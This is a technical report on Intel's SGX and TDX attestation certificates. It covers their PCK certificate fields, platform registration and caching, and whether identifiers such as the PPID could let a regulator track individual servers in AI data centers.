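# Intel's per-server attestation certificates for SGX and TDX, and whether they can identify servers to a regulator

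## What remote attestation is and why Intel lets others verify it

Remote attestation is a way to check remotely what software a computer is running and whether its hardware is genuine. The computer produces a signed statement about its software, and anyone who trusts the maker of its processor can check the signature. Intel offers this on its server processors as part of two security features, Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). To make this possible, Intel issues certificates for individual servers, each containing an identifier for that machine. Intel meant the certificates for cloud customers deciding whether to trust a rented machine with their data. A government might want to use them to keep track of particular servers, such as those in a data center that trains AI models.

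### Signatures, certificates and revocation lists

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related large numbers, called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature using only the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the message since it was signed. It does not reveal who owns the key pair, because anyone can generate a pair and attach any name to it.

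Certificates deal with that problem. In a certificate, an issuer whom others already trust signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain person or device. In an introduction to its older attestation scheme, Intel compares the issuer to a notary who watched someone sign. The issuer's own key may need a certificate from a higher issuer, and so on, forming a certificate chain that ends at a root key the verifier has to accept on trust. For SGX and TDX, the root belongs to Intel. According to Intel's certificate specification, two intermediate authorities sit below the root, one for servers with a single processor package (the unit that fits in a socket) and one for servers with several.

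Private keys sometimes leak. Anyone with a copy can then sign as the owner, and the certificate will still look valid. Issuers therefore publish revocation lists, which are signed lists of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. A revocation list protects only verifiers who fetch a recent copy, and the issuer can list only certificates whose keys it knows have leaked.

### What SGX and TDX protect

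A company that rents a cloud server can encrypt its data on disk and on the network, but the processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. On an ordinary server, this exposes the data to the provider's administrators and to the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, lets a programmer put part of a program in an enclave, a region of memory closed to all other software on the machine, including the operating system. TDX came with the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable server processors. It gives similar protection to a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain.

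*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes TDX's threat model, in which an attacker may control the hypervisor, the boot firmware and the attached devices, and may have physical access to the machine. The processor encrypts each trust domain's memory with a separate key that never leaves the chip. The host can still refuse to run the customer's software at any time. Cheng and colleagues also see no defense against a physical attack that restores old contents to memory, and the threat model excludes attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or timing. The customer also has to trust Intel, both for the hardware and for the software that Intel signs.

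None of this helps a customer whose software isn't actually running inside a trust domain. The customer sees only the server's network traffic, so a dishonest provider could run the software on an emulator and send back the expected replies. Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, points out that software can simulate any computing hardware, so the real hardware must hold a secret that a simulator lacks.

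The customer therefore asks for a quote before sending anything sensitive. A quote is a signed statement of what an enclave or trust domain is running. It contains measurements, which are short fingerprints of the loaded software, and the versions of the platform's security components. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the customer gives the provider a virtual machine with an encrypted disk but keeps the decryption key. When the trust domain starts, a small program inside it obtains a quote and sends it to the customer's server. That server releases the key only if the measurements match the values it expects. To stop the provider from sending an old quote, a verifier can include a fresh random number in the request and check that the quote contains it.

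### Who signs what

Three signatures connect a quote to Intel's issuing authorities.

The quoting enclave, a small Intel-supplied program that runs in its own enclave, signs the quote. It generates a key pair on the server and uses it only to sign quotes. The private key in this pair is the attestation key. A stranger has no reason to trust this key yet, because the server generated it itself.

Another Intel enclave on the same server, the provisioning certification enclave (PCE), certifies the attestation key. It confirms that it is communicating with a legitimate quoting enclave on that server, then signs the public half of the attestation key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The PCE computes the PCK from secret keys held in the hardware and the current version of the server's trusted computing base (TCB). The TCB is the hardware, microcode and firmware on which the security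 of a quote depends. Each server has its own PCK, which changes when the TCB is updated.

Intel then certifies the PCK, which it can do because it shares a secret with the processor. Sharemind's *Intel SGX Remote Attestation* explains that each processor has its own root key, and that Intel keeps a copy to support attestation. Servers with several processor packages also create shared keys at assembly, which the operator has to register with Intel. In both cases, Intel issues a PCK certificate. A verifier who accepts Intel's root certificate can use the PCK certificate to check the signature on the attestation key, and then use the attestation key to check the quote.

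The PCK is the relevant key for recognizing a server, because a quoting enclave can generate a new attestation key and the measurements in a quote describe software that could run on thousands of identical machines.

TDX relies on SGX for this arrangement, so one kind of certificate serves both technologies. When a trust domain requests a statement about itself, the processor produces a report and protects it with a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that takes a secret key both to make and to check. That key stays inside the processor, so a remote customer cannot check the report, but an SGX enclave on the same machine can, using a special processor instruction. The quoting enclave runs that instruction and, if the check succeeds, signs the report, which turns it into a quote that outsiders can verify. An operator who wants TDX attestation must therefore switch on both SGX and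 TDX in the server's BIOS (its startup firmware). Two more recent papers on protected virtual machines, *Proof of Cloud* (2025) and *SoK* (2025), describe the same dependence.

### EPID, the anonymous scheme

Intel designed its first attestation scheme for SGX to avoid identifying machines. With ordinary signatures, anyone who verifies two messages against the same public key knows that one device signed both. The key can therefore be used to track the device, which is a drawback on a personal laptop. Intel instead used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme developed by its cryptographers Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li. Each device in a group has its own private key, but a single public key verifies all of their signatures. According to Intel, a verifier who checks a hundred signatures cannot tell whether they came from a hundred devices or from one. Chen, Zhang and Lai (2019)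 report in *OPERA* that Intel grouped machines by processor type and TCB version, with millions in each group.

*Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, a set of slides by Brickell and Li, explains how to ban a device without learning which device it is. Each device has a secret number *f*. Each signature includes a base *B* and the value *K* = *B*<sup>*f*</sup>, and computing *f* from *B* and *K* is infeasible. If a signature is found to be fraudulent, its pair (*B*, *K*) goes on a revocation list. Every device that signs afterwards must prove, without revealing *f*, that its own secret would not have produced *K* from that *B*. The banned device cannot give this proof, so its signatures stop working.

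The choice of *B* determines whether a verifier can link a device's signatures. If the device picks *B* at random each time, a verifier cannot tell that two signatures came from the same device. If it derives *B* from the verifier's name, that verifier can recognize a returning device, but two verifiers cannot combine their records to identify a device they have both seen.

Under EPID, the quoting enclave also encrypted every quote so that only Intel's online attestation service could open it, a feature unrelated to group signatures. The customer forwarded the quote to Intel and got back a signed verdict. Neither the customer nor Intel could tell from the quote which machine had made it, but Intel saw which customer was asking, which enclave the customer was checking and who had signed that enclave's code. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the round trip to Intel took about 195 milliseconds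 on average, which is slow for applications that attest constantly.

Swami thought the anonymity was weaker than Intel claimed. To join a group, a machine first had to send Intel its Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a long-term identifier of the hardware, so Intel knew which machines had joined. Swami also argued that SGX signatures were never unlinkable, because the first 128 bits of *B* always contained the customer's ID. This looks too strong, because by Brickell and Li's account two signatures can be linked only when the whole of *B* is the same, not just the beginning. Swami's further objection, which is harder to answer, was that only Intel could check a quote, so customers had to take Intel's word for the result, and Intel could lie about it or a third party could force it to.

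### Why DCAP replaced it

In December 2018 Intel released Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), a set of software and services that lets other parties verify quotes themselves. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) attributes the release to consistent feedback from large enterprises and service providers that wanted to run their own attestation. An Intel orientation guide gives more specific reasons. Many data centers do not let their servers reach the internet during operation, some organizations dislike leaving trust decisions to an outsider, and peer-to-peer applications work poorly if every check has to go through one company. The guide also mentions environments whose requirements conflict with the privacy that EPID provides.

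That last reason matters most here. A company that runs thousands of its own servers does not want them to be anonymous to it, and Intel presents the loss of anonymity as something operators may need. On its current page for developers, *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*, Intel says one use of DCAP is to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted".

DCAP replaces the group signature with an ordinary signature in a standard scheme, ECDSA, and the group's public key with a PCK certificate for the particular server. An operator can download the certificates while setting up its servers and cache them locally. Verification then requires no contact with Intel, although the operator has to refresh the revocation lists and TCB data before they expire. Intel no longer sees each check, but verification still depends on its root key and the data it publishes.

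Under the earlier design, Intel also decided which enclaves could read a machine's hardware identifier, the PPID, partly to prevent abuse where privacy mattered. DCAP relies on a processor feature called Flexible Launch Control, which, according to Intel, gives that decision to the platform's owner.

Chen and colleagues noticed soon after the announcement that a PCK certificate can uniquely identify a platform, so anyone who receives one along with a quote learns which machine ran the enclave. In a public cloud, an attacker might use this to find out when its software shares a physical server with a victim's, and then try to spy on the victim from there. The operator could prevent this by keeping the certificates to itself and verifying quotes on its customers' behalf. But then the customers have to trust the operator again, and a dishonest operator could run their enclaves on machines without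 SGX and report that every check had passed. A regulator faces the same choice between seeing the certificates, which would let it identify the machines, and trusting the operator's verification.

Intel no longer supports EPID, which leaves DCAP as the only form of remote attestation it supports for SGX. Its large server chips have supported only DCAP since the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors, a change Intel attributes mainly to data center customers who wanted more control and less reliance on its infrastructure. According to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, the company discontinued all versions of the online EPID service on April 2, 2025. Many of the products that had used the service were past the end of their support, and newer ones worked only with DCAP.

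### What a regulator would ask

Suppose a regulator keeps a list of the servers in an AI data center, and one of those servers sends the regulator a quote with a complete certificate chain and valid signatures. This would satisfy a cloud customer who only wanted to know whether certain software was running on genuine, up-to-date Intel hardware, but the regulator has four other questions.

The certificate helps most directly with checking whether a server is the same one as before, because it carries an identifier for the platform. How much it helps depends on how long the identifier lasts, who can change it, and whether a thief could use the server's key on another machine.

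Intel's signature on a PCK certificate ties a key to a piece of hardware, but it does not show who owns the server. Hardware can change owners, and the processor performs the same computations for any of them.

The verifier receives a quote over a network and cannot tell from its signatures alone which building or country the server is in.

Quotes cannot show whether any servers are missing from the list, because each quote is evidence only about the server that produced it. An operator can leave SGX switched off in a server's BIOS or never connect the server to the regulator. The regulator could then verify every quote it receives and still not know that the server exists.

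## What one PCK certificate says about one server

A PCK certificate is a file of a little over a kilobyte in X.509, the standard format that websites also use for their certificates. Its subject field, which in a website's certificate names the site, contains the phrase "Intel SGX PCK Certificate" followed by Intel's name and home city, and is identical for every server. Only the serial number, the public key and a block of extra fields that Intel defined for SGX can distinguish one server from another.

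Revision 1.4 of Intel's certificate profile (Intel, 2020) describes these fields and the certificates above the PCK certificate in the chain. Revision 1.5 adds at least one value, which appears in source code published by Fortanix, a company that makes SGX software.

### The certificates above it

The root certificate is at the top of the chain. Intel signed it with the root key itself, and it stays valid until the end of 2049. Intel uses the same key to sign the certificates of two intermediate certificate authorities (CAs), the Processor CA for single-package servers and the Platform CA for the rest. Those certificates are valid for about 15 years, and PCK certificates for about seven. The split between the two CAs follows the history of SGX. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that SGX came out first on client machines, then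 on single-socket servers, and needed further changes to work across several packages.

The root key also signs a TCB signing certificate, valid for about seven years. Intel uses the certified key to sign its data on which patch levels are current for each processor model. A verifier needs this data to evaluate a quote, but the TCB signing certificate does not certify any particular machine.

The profile does not allow the intermediate CAs to create further CAs or a PCK to issue X.509 certificates. To certify an attestation key, the provisioning certification enclave (PCE) instead uses the PCK to sign an enclave report containing a hash of that key. Ordinary certificate software can therefore check the chain only as far as the PCK certificate. To check the rest, a verifier needs software that can process Intel's quote format.

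The root CA and both intermediate CAs each publish a revocation list. Someone checking a PCK certificate needs the root CA's list and the list from the intermediate CA that issued the certificate.

### The fields that Intel added

Intel does not encrypt the extra fields, so anyone with a copy of the certificate can read them.

| Field | Size or range | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| PPID | 16 bytes | One processor package or one assembled platform |
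| PIID | 16 bytes | One assembled platform with several packages |
| FMSPC | 6 bytes | Processor family, model, stepping, platform type and any customized product variant |
| PCE-ID | 2 bytes | The version of the PCE that generates the PPID and the PCK |
| SGX type | 0, 1 or 2 | The kind of memory protection |
| 16 component versions | 0 to 255 each | Security versions of microcode and firmware components |
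| PCESVN | 0 to 65,535 | Security version of the PCE |
| CPUSVN | 16 bytes | Security version of the processor's TCB as a whole |
| Dynamic Platform | true or false | Whether the operator can add processor packages later |
| Cached Keys | true or false | Whether Intel stores the platform's root keys |
| SMT Enabled | true or false | Whether simultaneous multithreading, which lets a core run more than one thread at once, is on |

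Only the Platform CA includes the PIID and the last three fields in its certificates. The rest are mandatory in every PCK certificate.

The PPID and the PIID are the only extra fields that identify a machine. Intel defines the PPID as unique to a "processor package or platform instance", and which applies depends on the server. On a server with one package, the PPID belongs to the chip, so it would presumably stay with the chip if the chip were moved to another motherboard. On a server with several packages, where Intel bases attestation on the shared keys, the PPID belongs to the whole set. A two-socket server therefore has one PPID, so a regulator counting PPIDs would count servers rather than processors.

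The PIID also identifies the assembled set, and Intel's profile gives little detail on how the two differ. Both stay the same when the TCB changes. Resetting the platform's SGX keys replaces the PIID. A registry cannot rely on the PIID alone, because single-package servers do not have one.

The FMSPC identifies the processor's family, model and stepping (the revision of the chip design), along with the type of platform. All servers of the same kind share it, and a verifier uses it to find the right TCB data. The SGX type is similarly broad. Revision 1.4 allows only "standard" and "scalable", and Fortanix's code includes a third value, "scalable with integrity". Fortanix explains that scalable machines protect only the confidentiality of enclave memory, while machines of the third type also protect its integrity (guarding against unauthorized changes). Its example of a scalable machine is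 a type of server Microsoft rents out in Azure.

The PCE-ID is harder to classify because it refers to Intel software rather than hardware. In the manual for its quote library, Intel (2025) defines it as the version of the PCE used to generate the PPID and the PCK. It is 0000 in Intel's published sample data. For a registry, it works like a model field because huge numbers of servers share it.

The component versions, the PCESVN and the CPUSVN describe a patch state. The certificate gives the 16 component versions only as numbers, and Intel explains some of them in its separate TCB data. For one processor model, the first component is a microcode update that the BIOS loads early in startup, and the second is a microcode update that the operating system or hypervisor loads later. Others are firmware modules, and several are unused.

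These are security version numbers, which Intel raises only for changes that affect security, so two servers with different firmware releases can have the same numbers. The CPUSVN seems to add little to the component versions. In Fortanix's test data, the component versions are 13, 13, 2, 4, 1, 128 and 3, followed by nine zeros, and the 16 bytes of the CPUSVN are the same numbers in the same order. The CPUSVN also matches the component versions in Intel's sample certificate. A reader cannot always tell which of two patch states is newer. If one server is ahead on the first component and behind on the second, Fortanix's code treats their patch states as unordered.

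The three flags are settings that can differ between two servers of the same model, but each has only two possible values, so they barely help distinguish one server from another.

Intel's documentation for its certificate service includes a sample certificate, valid from July 27, 2020 to July 27, 2027. Its PPID is AE0711A93D4EBCEA177DF9F0C2D2BA08, its PIID is 38729A2465075A4E00E00BB95AF87CEB and its FMSPC is 8FFC0A020000. These are evidently test values, since the PCESVN is 19,693, compared with 9 in Fortanix's data. But the PPID and PIID still illustrate what a regulator would see, which is two numbers that look random and reveal nothing about the server. A regulator could use them only by comparing them with an earlier record.

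### Why one server has many certificates

Each time a security update changes the server's PCK, the new public key needs its own certificate. The PPID does not depend on the TCB, so all of these certificates contain the same PPID.

Intel holds the root keys, so it can compute the public key for any patch level and issue the certificate before the server installs the update. An operator can ask the certificate service for the one certificate that Intel matches to the server's current patch level, or for certificates covering every level in the current TCB data for that processor family. If Intel lists six levels for a model, a server of that model can have six certificates at the same time. For servers with several packages, some certificates may be unavailable after a security update until the operator sends Intel new registration data. These servers can also have different certificates for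 different configurations, which the operator requests through a separate function of the service.

A server shows that it has reached the newest patch level by signing with the private key that matches the certificate for that level. The PCE cannot compute this key on a processor with older patches. Having the certificate is not enough, because Intel issues certificates ahead of time.

A server can use a certificate for a lower patch level than its own. Fortanix's code for choosing a certificate, which reimplements Intel's, sorts a server's certificates from the best patch level to the worst, then picks the first one with the right PCE-ID and no version number higher than the server's own. If a server falls between two of Intel's listed levels, it uses the certificate for the lower one. A newly updated server also uses a lower-level certificate until its operator downloads the new ones.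 The patch fields in a certificate are therefore a minimum, and a regulator who sees an old certificate in a new quote cannot conclude from it that the server is out of date.

### An example with two servers

Suppose an operator has two identical two-socket servers, A and B, at the same patch level in March. In June the operator installs a microcode update on A and downloads the new certificate. The values below are invented, and the long ones show only their first four digits.

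| Field | A in March | B in March | A in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Intel SGX PCK Certificate | Intel SGX PCK Certificate | Intel SGX PCK Certificate |
| Serial number | 41C7… | 9E02… | 5B6A… |
| Public key | D19A… | 37F0… | 8C55… |
| PPID | 7A3E… | C214… | 7A3E… |
| PIID | 19BD… | 60F8… | 19BD… |
| FMSPC | A0B06D000000 | A0B06D000000 | A0B06D000000 |
| PCE-ID | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| SGX type | 1 | 1 | 1 |
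| First four component versions | 7, 7, 3, 3 | 7, 7, 3, 3 | 8, 8, 3, 3 |
| PCESVN | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| CPUSVN | 0707… | 0707… | 0808… |
| Dynamic Platform | false | false | false |
| Cached Keys | true | true | true |
| SMT Enabled | true | true | true |

A's and B's March certificates match in every field that describes a model, a patch state or a setting, and differ only in serial number, public key, PPID and PIID. A's June certificate has the same PPID, PIID, model fields and settings as its March one, but the serial number, the public key, two of the component versions and the CPUSVN have changed.

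A regulator with only these three certificates would count three machines by public key or serial number, one by FMSPC, and two, the correct number, by PPID or PIID.

### What a registry should index

A registry of servers should use the PPID as its main index, with the PCE-ID stored beside it. The PPID is the only field that appears in every PCK certificate, differs between machines and stays the same through updates. Intel's service uses the same pair of values, and an operator sends it the encrypted PPID and the PCE-ID to get all of a server's certificates. Intel's verification library also extracts the PPID from the certificate for whoever is checking a quote, with a comment in the code that it can be used for "platform ownership checks". Those checks work only if the verifier already has a list of PPIDs and their owners, because the PPID itself doesn't identify the owner.

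The public key would be a poor index because it changes with the TCB. If a regulator listed 1,000 servers by public key and the operator then installed one security update on all of them, the next round of quotes could bring 1,000 unfamiliar keys. The regulator could not tell from the keys whether these were the same servers or replacements, so the operator could swap some servers unnoticed during an update.

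Serial numbers are even worse identifiers, because each belongs to a certificate rather than to a key or machine. If Intel replaced an expired certificate for the same patch level, the public key would stay the same but the serial number would change. A registry should still record serial numbers under each PPID, because X.509 revocation lists identify certificates by serial number. It could also store the PIID and the FMSPC. If a known PPID appeared with a different FMSPC, the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

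The registry also needs to check where its PPIDs come from, because an operator could type any 16 bytes into a form. Taking the PPID from a certificate with a valid chain rules out invented numbers, but certificates are not secret, and an operator could submit one for a server it has sold or scrapped. To show that it has a working machine with that PPID, the operator has to produce a quote that includes a fresh random number from the regulator.

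### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate has no field for an owner, so Intel does not need to issue a new one when the server is sold. It also contains no purchase record and no chassis or motherboard serial number that could be matched to an invoice. It gives no date from the server's history, since the start of the validity period applies only to the certificate.

The certificate also doesn't give the server's location. Its only network address points to Intel's revocation list. Even if it included the server's own address, that would be weak evidence of location, since operators can change addresses and route traffic through other places.

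For a regulator interested in AI, the most serious gap may be that the certificate doesn't show which graphics processors (GPUs) a server has, since GPUs do most of the computation in training. The FMSPC describes the Intel processor and the type of platform, but not what is plugged into it. A server with eight GPUs and a storage server with none could have the same FMSPC, and adding or removing GPUs would not change the PPID. A list of PPIDs is therefore a list of Intel hosts, and the regulator would need other evidence of how much AI hardware they contain.

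In the quote library manual, Intel suggests that a quoting enclave could add data about the customer, geography or network to an optional field in the quote. The PCE would then sign the data with the PCK. But the quoting enclave controls the contents of that field and cannot independently determine which country it is in. The signature would therefore show that the data came from that server, but not that they were true.

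### The QE-ID, a second identifier

An SGX quote can also carry the QE-ID, a 16-byte identifier that the quoting enclave generates. The QE-ID is not in the PCK certificate. Intel created it to solve a problem caused by the way Intel protects the PPID.

When software on a server requests the PPID from the PCE, it receives an encrypted version that only Intel's certificate service can decrypt. The encryption includes random data, so the result is different each time. This prevents anyone from using the encrypted value to track the server, but it also prevents the operator from using it to look up certificates it downloaded earlier. The operator can use the QE-ID for that instead, because it is stable. In Intel's *API Specification for PCCS*, the caching service that operators can run on their own networks uses the QE-ID and the PCE-ID together as the key for each platform's records.

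To compute the QE-ID, the quoting enclave first obtains a sealing key from the processor, the kind of key an enclave normally uses to encrypt data for storage on the same machine. This key depends on the processor's secrets, on who signed the enclave and on a value called the owner epoch. The enclave sets the security versions in its request to zero, so updates do not change the key. It then uses the key to compute a keyed checksum of a fixed 16-byte block, and the checksum is the QE-ID.

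A server's owner can change its QE-ID by setting a new value for the owner epoch in the BIOS, or by wiping the BIOS's flash memory. Intel therefore concludes that the QE-ID is not a true hardware identifier. An operator could use this to make one server look like two. A regulator who also had the certificates would notice that both QE-IDs led to the same PPID, at least if the operator had changed nothing else.

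No Intel certificate connects a QE-ID to a PPID, but a quote can. The quoting enclave puts the QE-ID in the quote's header and signs the header. If the quote also contains the full certificate chain, the verifier can read the PPID from the PCK certificate and record that the two identifiers belonged to the same server at the time of the quote.

Some quotes contain the PPID only in encrypted form, so a verifier who receives one can read the QE-ID but not the PPID. However, the verifier can send the encrypted PPID to Intel's certificate service, without a subscription, and get back certificates that contain the unencrypted PPID. This works for any single-socket server. For a server with several sockets, it works only if the operator has registered the platform and Intel has stored its root keys.

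Intel's test for a true hardware identifier is whether the owner can change it. By that test, the PPID of a single-package server comes much closer than that of a multi-package server, because it depends on a key inside the chip. The owner of a multi-package server can make the machine discard its shared keys and generate new ones.

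## Registering a server with Intel

Intel cannot issue a PCK certificate for a two-socket server when it makes the processors, because the keys that the certificate depends on do not exist yet. The processors generate them together when someone first boots the assembled server with SGX switched on. The operator then sends the encrypted keys to Intel's Registration Service. Until the service accepts them, the server can run enclaves but cannot attest to outside parties.

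### Why two processors need shared keys

Every processor package has its own secret keys in its fuses, tiny circuits that Intel sets permanently during manufacture. On a server with one package, all the keys an enclave requests derive from these, so the enclave gets the same keys on every core. Operating systems depend on this because they move running programs between cores. If a two-socket server used each package's own keys, an enclave could encrypt a file on one processor and be unable to decrypt it after moving to the other. Using separate keys would have required complex changes to operating systems, which Johnson and colleagues wanted to avoid. They also ruled out copying one package's keys to the other, because the keys would then have left the chip they identify.

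Johnson and colleagues solved this with a new set of random keys for the whole server, called the platform keys. The PCK derives from these, so the server has one PCK no matter which processor runs the provisioning certification enclave (PCE). They also required that a processor moved to another server stop using the old server's keys, and that a processor added to a server pass Intel's checks before it receives that server's existing keys.

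Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for operators of TDX servers, says that anyone who wants attestation from a Xeon Scalable server has to register it, even if it has only one processor. Intel's API documentation exempts single-processor servers, but that presumably refers to older chips such as the Xeon E3. TDX exists only on newer chips, so the PPID of any TDX server probably depends on replaceable platform keys rather than a key fixed in the chip.

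### The first boot

When the server starts, the BIOS looks in its flash memory for key blobs, which are encrypted copies of the platform keys from earlier boots. A new server has none, so the microcode (low-level code inside the processors) sets up an encrypted session between the two processors through ordinary memory, compares their configurations and generates random platform keys. Each processor encrypts a copy of the keys with its own hardware key, and the BIOS stores the two resulting blobs in flash. On later boots, the BIOS returns the blobs to the processors, so the server keeps the same keys. If one processor fails, the other can still decrypt its own copy.

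The microcode also produces the platform manifest. This contains information about both processors, a signature from each, and the platform keys, which the microcode encrypts with the Registration Service's public key. Each processor signs with a registration key that only its microcode can compute, using the hardware key and the microcode's security version. Intel issues a certificate for every processor's registration key and keeps these certificates in a database.

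The BIOS passes the manifest to the operating system through a UEFI variable, a named value that startup firmware and the operating system can share. By default, virtual machines cannot read this variable. A customer who rents part of a server therefore cannot register the server, and neither can a regulator without help from whoever controls the host.

### What the Registration Service checks

In the simplest procedure, an Intel program on the server sends the manifest to the Registration Service over the internet. The request consists of the manifest and ordinary web headers. It needs no account or subscription key and has no field for the owner's name, so an operator can register a server without identifying itself to Intel.

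The service finds both processors' certificates in its database, verifies the two signatures and confirms that Intel has not revoked either certificate. It also checks that the processors are compatible with each other and that the sockets form a valid arrangement. If any check fails, the service returns an error and does not record the server. PackageNotFound, one of the most common errors, can mean that the server contains a pre-production processor or that its BIOS has left SGX in a debug mode.

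Intel notes that a rejected server can still run SGX, although it cannot attest. The same is true of a server that nobody has tried to register, so an operator could use enclaves privately on machines that the Registration Service has never recorded.

If all the checks pass, the service records a new platform and replies with its PPID as 32 hexadecimal characters. The PCE outputs the PPID only in encrypted form, but this reply contains it in plaintext, so an operator who registers this way can list the server's PPID in a registry from the first day.

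### From the platform keys to a certificate

Intel allows only enclaves that it has signed to use the PCK. On the server, the PCE calculates the key from a platform key, the current patch level, and the PCE's identity and version. The calculation has no random input, so anyone with the same starting values would get the same result. The Registration Service has these values because it can decrypt the platform keys in the manifest and has the PCE's identity. It repeats the calculation and obtains the public half of the PCK without contacting the server again. For the older single-package servers, Intel needs no manifest because it kept a copy of the relevant fuse key when it made the processor.

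In ECDSA, the signature scheme that DCAP uses, a public key is computed from the private key. Intel's service therefore presumably produces the private key too, at least briefly, and could in principle sign as the server. Intel mentions only the public key in its descriptions. It also says that the platform keys alone cannot decrypt data that enclaves have stored, because the keys for that data also depend on another value unique to the platform.

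Once the Registration Service has accepted the server, the operator can request its first certificate from the Provisioning Certification Service (PCS). The request contains the encrypted PPID, the PCE-ID and two values that describe the server's patch level. According to enclaive's *dcap attestation framework*, a page in a software vendor's documentation, the enclave that requests the PPID supplies the key that the PCE uses to encrypt it, in this case the PCS's key. The PCS takes the public half of the PCK from the Registration Service, puts it in a certificate signed by the Platform CA, and returns the certificate with the rest of its chain.

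### Direct and indirect registration

Intel offers indirect registration as an alternative for operators who do not want Intel to store their servers' platform keys. The operator sends the manifest to the PCS in a request for certificates. The PCS forwards the manifest to the Registration Service, which uses the platform keys to compute the PCK and then discards them.

| | Direct registration | Indirect registration |
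|---|---|---|
| First recipient of the manifest | Registration Service | PCS |
| What Intel receives | Information about each processor, the processors' signatures and the encrypted platform keys | The same, with the PCE-ID and sometimes the patch level |
| What Intel keeps | The manifest, including the platform keys | "Standard platform metadata", without the platform keys |
| What Intel sends back | The PPID; certificates need a separate request | Certificates |
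| What a later request must contain | The encrypted PPID or the manifest | The manifest |
| Cached Keys field in the certificate | true | false |
| What the operator keeps | Key blobs and certificates | Key blobs, certificates and the manifest |

Intel does not define "standard platform metadata". The metadata must include something that identifies the platform, because the Registration Service returns an error if the operator later tries to register the same platform directly. The service includes the PPID in the certificates, so it has the PPID when it issues them. Intel says the service cannot recompute the PPID later without the platform keys, which is why an indirectly registered server needs its manifest for every request. Intel does not say whether it keeps the PPID or copies of the certificates.

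The first registration fixes the policy. If that registration was direct, Intel stores the platform keys from every later manifest, even one that arrives through the PCS. If it was indirect, the operator can switch to direct registration only by resetting the server's SGX keys.

The choice also affects how much a regulator depends on the operator. An encrypted PPID is enough to get a server's certificates from Intel only if the server was registered directly. After indirect registration, the regulator needs the manifest, which the operator can withhold unless a law or contract requires sharing it.

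### Registering servers that are offline

The server does not need an internet connection for either kind of registration. Only one of the five procedures Intel describes is automatic. It uses the program that sends the manifest directly to Intel at startup, and the BIOS leaves this option off by default. For manual direct registration, a retrieval tool writes the server's details to a file, and the operator sends the manifest from that file to Intel, using another computer if necessary.

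The remaining three procedures are indirect. In one, a single server sends its details to a caching service, which passes them to Intel. In another, an operator can collect files from many servers, submit them in one batch from a computer with internet access, and load the resulting certificates into a central cache. In the last, the operator copies each certificate back to the server it belongs to. The computer that contacts Intel does not have to support TDX, so Intel may never communicate with the server, and the network address Intel sees could belong to a laptop in another country.

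Operators who use the retrieval tool have to keep the manifest file it saves. After reading the manifest, the tool marks registration as complete in the BIOS, which then stops providing the manifest on later boots. Intel treats the manifest as sensitive because it contains hardware identifiers that an owner may want to hide from other software. An operator who loses the file has to reset the server's SGX keys to get a new manifest, which can give an indirectly registered server a new PPID.

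### The operator's cache

Under the PCS terms of use, operators must keep copies of certificates and verification data for production systems instead of fetching them from Intel each time. Intel allows direct queries for occasional tests, and publishes the Provisioning Certificate Caching Service (PCCS) as an open-source example of a cache. An operator can run one cache for a whole data center or one on each server. Certificates need little maintenance between security updates, but the other data a verifier uses (the collateral) needs refreshing at least every 30 days.

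The PCCS has three modes. In LAZY mode, it contacts Intel when a server requests a certificate that is not in the cache. In REQ mode, it contacts Intel when the operator submits a server's details. In OFFLINE mode, it only queues the details, and an administrator imports the certificates from elsewhere.

For each server, the PCCS stores the QE-ID, the PCE-ID, the patch level, the encrypted PPID, the certificates and, for a multi-package server, the manifest. According to Intel, an administrator can export this list for chosen processor models. The cache is therefore a partial inventory of the data center, already kept for other reasons, that an inspector could ask to see. But it is only as complete as the operator makes it, and it keeps little history because a new manifest from a known server replaces the old one.

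Under the rules in Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*, anyone requesting PCK certificates from the PCS had to register with Intel for an API key. Intel's current documentation makes the key optional but recommends one for production. All anonymous users share one rate limit, while a user with a subscription key gets a separate quota. The key could help Intel link a server to an account, but an operator can avoid this by making requests anonymously under the shared limit.

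### When an operator has to register again

Intel lists five events that require registration:

- the first boot
- an SGX factory reset
- a TCB recovery (Intel's process for moving servers to a patched TCB) that affects platform firmware other than the TDX module, the Intel software that manages trust domains
- adding or swapping a processor
- losing the flash contents that hold the shared platform keys

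Intel does not publish a table showing which identifiers survive each event. The server derives both the PPID and the PCK from the platform keys, so both change when the processors generate an entirely new set of these keys. Unlike the PPID, the PCK also depends on the patch level.

Intel's guide to multi-package registration doesn't mention the PIID. It does say that the processors create a new "platform instance" whenever they establish new platform keys, and the PIID identifies a platform instance. Intel's certificate profile directly covers only TCB changes and key resets, so the other PIID entries in the table are inferences from the guide.

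| Event | Registration needed | PPID | PIID | PCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First boot | Yes | Created | Created (inferred) | Created |
| Ordinary reboot | No | Same | Same (inferred) | Same |
| Processors change sockets | No | Same | Same (inferred) | Same |
| Operator removes one processor | No | Same | Same (inferred) | Same |
| Server returns to older microcode | No | Same | Same | Returns to an earlier PCK |
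| Update to the TDX module only | No | Same | Same | Same (inferred) |
| TCB recovery affecting other firmware | Yes | Same | Same | New |
| New processor joins with Intel's approval | Yes | Same | Same (inferred) | Same |
| New processor, with new platform keys | Yes | New | New (inferred) | New |
| SGX factory reset | Yes | New | New | New |
| Flash wiped, no backup | Yes | New | New (inferred) | New |
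| Flash wiped, key blobs restored | No | Same | Same (inferred) | Same |

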